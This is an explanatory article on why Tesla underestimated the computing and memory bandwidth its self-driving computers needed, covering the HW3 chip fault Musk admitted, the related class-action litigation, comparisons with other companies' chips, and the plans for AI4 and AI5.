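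On 16 October 2026, three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out that certification because the plaintiffs had not shown that every class member had been exposed to the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The judges did not decide whether the statement was false. The case is still pending, and the drivers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to consider certification, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

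The ruling matters in practice because few people will pay for their own lawsuit to recover $8,000. Tesla's purchase agreement also sends disputes to private arbitration unless the buyer opts out by letter within 30 days.

David Waller, the Kentucky owner whom Migliaccio & Rathod represent, did opt out. In 2020 he paid $81,790 for a Model S and another $7,000 for FSD. His suit, filed in June 2026, seeks to represent buyers nationwide with any hardware up to HW3. Musk's April admission gives Waller stronger evidence that the claim was wrong than the California plaintiffs had at certification. But Waller says he relied on sources including the order page and more than a dozen press articles, and another buyer may have read none of them. That difference between buyers undid the California classes, and the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind the court hearing his case. The suit is also weaker because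 it includes first-generation cars, which Tesla had stopped building by the time it announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving.

Tesla has also faced legal action in Australia and Austria over what it said its cars could do.

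## Why was the computing need underestimated twice?

Tesla sized each computer for the networks it was building at the time, then changed how it built those networks. HW2 was too slow for the larger image networks that Karpathy described in 2018. HW3 was fast enough for those, but later networks needed more memory bandwidth than it had. In December 2026 Musk said a fault in the HW3 chip had made this shortage worse.

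### From labelled images to driving commands

In 2019 Tesla's networks mostly labelled single images, marking lane lines, vehicles and traffic lights. In a talk late that year, Karpathy said Autopilot used 48 networks that together made about 1,000 different predictions. Handwritten code combined the results from the cameras and decided how to drive.

Such networks need a lot of arithmetic but few weights. The hypothetical first layer with 64 filters has only 1,728 weights, but it uses each one at a million points in every image. ResNet-50, a standard image network of the period, has about 26 million weights. At 8 bits each, those weights would fit in the 32 megabytes of fast memory beside one of HW3's accelerators, so the chip would seldom have to fetch them from main memory.

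Combining the cameras' results afterwards worked badly. A small error in judging distance from one image can put a kerb metres out of place, and a lorry alongside the car may appear in three images, none of which shows enough of it. At Tesla's AI Day in August 2021, Karpathy described a network that takes in all eight images together and produces one layout of the surrounding road. It also stores recent results, adding to them every 27 milliseconds and every metre travelled, so it can keep track of a car that has passed behind a lorry, or an arrow on the road that is no longer in view.

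A transformer, the design behind large language models, merges the images. For each place on the ground, it calculates which parts of which images are relevant. That takes many comparisons and produces large intermediate results, which are harder to keep on the chip.

At the next AI Day, in September 2022, Tesla's engineers said the car's networks had about a billion weights in total, roughly 40 times as many as ResNet-50. They also described software that spread the networks across both of HW3's chips. This gave Tesla more computing power, but it gave up some of the redundancy it had advertised in 2019, though one chip may still be able to stop the car.

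Version 12 of FSD, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of city-driving code with one network trained on millions of video clips, according to its release notes. The network turns video into driving commands. It has to learn behavior such as giving way to a cyclist from examples instead of written rules, so anything it has learned about rare situations has to be stored in its weights.

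Tesla released version 13 at the end of 2024 for AI4 cars only. In August 2025 Musk wrote that Tesla was training a model with about ten times as many weights. Tesla tends to publish such multiples rather than sizes, so outsiders cannot tell how large the current model is. Tesla had sent HW3's design to be manufactured in August 2017, more than six years before version 12 reached customers, so the chip's designers could not have measured how much computing the later network would need.

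### When memory runs out before arithmetic

A billion weights do not fit in a few dozen megabytes of on-chip memory. The chip has to fetch them from main memory each time it runs the network, which is 36 times a second if it keeps pace with the cameras. Dividing the bandwidth by 36 gives the largest set of weights it can fetch in time:

| | Bandwidth per chip (gigabytes per second) | Weights per pass, one chip (gigabytes) | Weights per pass, two chips sharing (gigabytes) |
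|---|---|---|---|
| HW3, inferred from Musk's account | 28 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| HW3, published | 68 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| AI4, published | 224 | 6.2 | 12.4 |

At 8 bits per weight, a gigabyte holds a billion weights. The calculation assumes that the chip reads every weight once per pass, keeps none of them for the next pass and uses its entire bandwidth for weights. The last assumption is generous, because images and intermediate results also use bandwidth, and memory rarely sustains its peak rate. But a network can have twice as many weights if it runs 18 times a second or uses 4-bit weights.

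Either arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip runs a network, depending on how often the network uses each weight after fetching it. One HW3 chip performs about 72 trillion operations per second and reads 68 gigabytes per second from memory. It can therefore do about 1,060 operations, or 530 multiplications and as many additions, for every byte it reads. An image filter uses each weight far more than 530 times, so arithmetic is the limit. A typical transformer layer uses each weight once for every item in its input, such as a patch of an image. If the input has fewer than about 530 items, the arithmetic units have to wait for memory.

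The extreme case is a network that produces its output one piece at a time, as language models produce words. For each piece, it has to read all its weights and uses each one only once. On HW3, the arithmetic units would be idle about 99.8% of the time, and making them ten times faster would not produce the output any sooner.

HW3 used fairly slow main memory, which was a sensible saving for the image networks of 2017. Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Musk was calling memory bandwidth "the choke point".

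### The fault in HW3

Musk also said in April that HW3 had "only one eighth of the memory bandwidth of Hardware 4", but the published figures are 68 gigabytes per second for HW3 and 224 for Hardware 4, a factor of 3.3.

Musk explained the difference at the shareholder meeting on 3 December, when an owner asked about HW3's low bandwidth. According to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), he said that HW3's effective bandwidth was about an eighth of AI4's, although the design had called for a third. He blamed a third party's design in the chip's network controller and likened the problem to a hardware defect.

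Chip companies often license ready-made circuit designs instead of developing every part themselves. The network inside the chip carries data between the memory connection, the processor cores and the accelerators. If its controller is slow, weights reach the accelerators late even when the memory could deliver them faster.

Musk said that HW3 had one-eighth of AI4's effective bandwidth, but he did not give a speed. WinFuture's *Elon Musk räumt Chip-Defekt bei vier Millionen Elektroautos ein* (Dressler, 2026) explains that Electrek calculated the figure of 28 gigabytes per second. That is one-eighth of 224, and would mean that HW3 achieves about 41% of its published bandwidth of 68. In April, however, Electrek (2026) had put AI4's bandwidth at about 384 gigabytes per second, and an eighth of that is 48. The lower AI4 figure fits Musk's account better, because 68 is roughly a third of 224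 but less than a fifth of 384. Even so, because Musk was comparing effective bandwidths, HW3's true figure is below 28 if AI4 also falls short of its peak.

Tesla could have missed the fault at first. The published memory bandwidth of 68 gigabytes per second is a theoretical peak, calculated by multiplying the width of the memory connection by its signalling speed rather than measured. HW3's rating of 2,300 frames per second came from running a network, but a network that stayed mostly in on-chip memory would have put little load on the slow memory controller. The fault would have become serious only when the networks outgrew the on-chip memory.

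Musk did not name the supplier or say when Tesla discovered the problem. IT之家 noted that Tesla had previously blamed HW3's shortfall on self-driving needing more computing power than expected. The date matters because a wrong forecast is easier to defend than a company continuing to sell a part it knew was faulty. Dressler also pointed out that the law may treat a hardware defect differently from a miscalculation. About 9,500 owners from 42 countries have joined an initiative, organised in the Netherlands, that is preparing legal action.

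The 2022 figure of a billion weights allows a rough check of Musk's account. Reading a billion 8-bit weights 36 times a second takes 36 gigabytes per second. A fully working HW3 chip could manage that, but a chip limited to 28 gigabytes per second would need to share the work with a second one. This fits Tesla's decision to use both chips, but a single chip may also have lacked the computing capacity, and Tesla may not have run every network on every frame.

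HW3 might have been inadequate even without the fault. At its full 68 gigabytes per second, the chip could have fetched weights at less than a third of AI4's speed, and customers' AI4 cars do not yet drive unsupervised.

### What other companies expected

Nvidia also raised its estimate. In 2016, according to Electrek, it thought a Level 5 car would need two Drive PX 2 computers, which could perform 48 trillion operations per second if it meant the full boards. In October 2017 it announced Pegasus, a computer for driverless taxis that could perform 320 trillion, almost seven times its earlier figure, 27 times the rating of HW2 and more than twice that of the later HW3. But no driverless taxi was running on Pegasus at the time, so its specification didn't establish how much computing driving requires.

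Mobileye settled on a lower figure, 176 trillion operations per second, for the EyeQ Ultra, a single chip for Level 4 cars that it announced in January 2022. It argued that using a chip efficiently mattered more than the chip's peak speed. It also planned to use detailed maps, radar and lidar, which supply information that Tesla's networks have to infer from images. Mobileye's figure was also a design target, since it had not yet made the chip.

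These companies' ratings were closer to each other than to Tesla's 2016 figure of 12 trillion operations per second, which gives some reason to think HW2 had far too little computing power. They are weaker evidence about HW3, whose 144 trillion was not far below Mobileye's figure. HW3's problem was bandwidth, which none of these ratings measure.

For a technical report in June 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, trained transformers of many sizes on 500,000 hours of driving data. The models learned to predict how other road users would move and to plan the car's own path. Their error fell along a power law as the computing used in training increased, so each doubling brought a similar proportional improvement. Larger models also drove better in simulations where the car's actions affected what happened next.

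The researchers found that the best model size grew roughly as the 1.5 power of the best amount of data. At a budget where the best amount of data was ten times larger, the best model would therefore have roughly 30 times the weights. If the same holds for Tesla's networks, a company that collects more driving video will keep wanting a larger model, and so more memory bandwidth in the car.

However, Waymo's curve does not show how much computing a model needs before it is safe to leave unsupervised, and it mainly covers computing used in training, not in the car. The models also worked from a processed description of the scene, so the experiment left out the work of interpreting raw video.

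### How far smaller models can help

Better software can reduce the work a car's computer has to do. Waymo's researchers found that a small model could compete with a larger one if they ran it several times and grouped its answers, but only up to a point. Beyond that, the larger model made better use of the same computing power.

Another method is distillation, in which engineers train a large model and then train a small one to imitate it. A recording of a human driver shows only the path the driver took. The large model's output can also include probabilities for the alternatives, so the small model learns more from each example. Waymo has described using distillation to produce the models that run in its cars.

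Musk makes a similar case for AI4. He told shareholders in December that its software was about ten times as efficient as in early 2025 and had not reached the hardware's limit, according to 东方财富网's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026). He added that such gains take a lot of computing in Tesla's data centres. In effect, Tesla can do more computing once, during training, so that the computer in every car has less to do.

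A tenfold gain would exceed the eightfold difference in memory bandwidth between HW3 and AI4. If it applied fully to memory traffic, HW3 could now do roughly what AI4 did in early 2025. But Musk did not define "efficient", and AI4 cars still needed a supervising driver then. Dressler reported that Musk left open whether version 15 would ever come to HW3.

Better software reduces the computing needed for each level of driving ability, but Tesla keeps aiming for a higher level, which needs more. HW3 fell behind because the higher targets added to the computing need faster than better software reduced it. Nobody has shown that this must also happen to AI4.

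### Where AI4 stands

Tesla maintains that AI4 is enough for unsupervised FSD. Musk said in December that he was 99% confident it would be able to work worldwide in 2027, though governments might not allow it.

Tesla is nevertheless planning a revision, probably called AI4.1 or AI4 Plus. Ro's (2026) *Tesla admits HW3 isn't enough for FSD, will set up micro factories* reports that it doubles the memory from 16 to 32 gigabytes per chip, for a total of 64. ClubAlfa's *The HW3 ghost* adds that production is due in 2027, if Samsung agrees, and that Musk expects about 10% more processing power and memory bandwidth.

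Doubling the memory does little to ease the limit Musk named in April. With 10% more bandwidth, a chip could fetch about 6.8 gigabytes of weights per pass instead of 6.2. Reading all 32 gigabytes would take about 0.13 seconds, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 3.6 metres. The extra space could hold a longer record of recent video, or a network with many specialised sets of weights that reads only a few of them on each pass. The revision therefore suggests that Tesla's engineers want room for larger models, but it doesn't prove that AI4 is inadequate.

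The status of AI4.5, an interim computer, is less certain. Electrek wrote in April that Tesla was shipping it, but in December Dressler relayed a report that Tesla had cancelled it because of memory bandwidth problems. If the later report is right, bandwidth has now caused problems in a second Tesla computer.

AI5, the next full generation, should enter volume production in the second quarter of 2027. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) put its computing power at about ten times AI4's. From a picture of the first sample, Tom's Hardware estimated a memory bandwidth of 768 to 1,536 gigabytes per second, depending on the type of memory. That is about three to seven times AI4's 224, so arithmetic speed may again be growing faster than bandwidth. Tesla intends AI5 for its humanoid robots, and the chip reportedly uses so much power now that it could shorten a car's range.

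The best evidence that AI4 is enough for full self-driving comes from Tesla's driverless taxis. The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, is running in several Texas cities, and Tesla plans to expand to Las Vegas and Arizona. These cars presumably use AI4, since AI5 is not yet in volume production. Musk said that, as far as Tesla knew, its taxi service had not injured anyone. But a taxi service can choose its streets and call on people for help. Tesla's staff currently move stuck Cybercabs remotely, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). The software that would let owners do this was unfinished when Tesla said it would sell a few of the cars in December.

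Customers' other AI4 cars still need a supervising driver, even with version 15 of FSD. 凤凰网科技 reported that Tesla rates the new version as 25 times better than the last at handling critical safety situations. How safe that makes it depends on how often the old version failed. If the old version made a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, the new one would make one every 25,000 miles, or about one every two years for a typical American driver.
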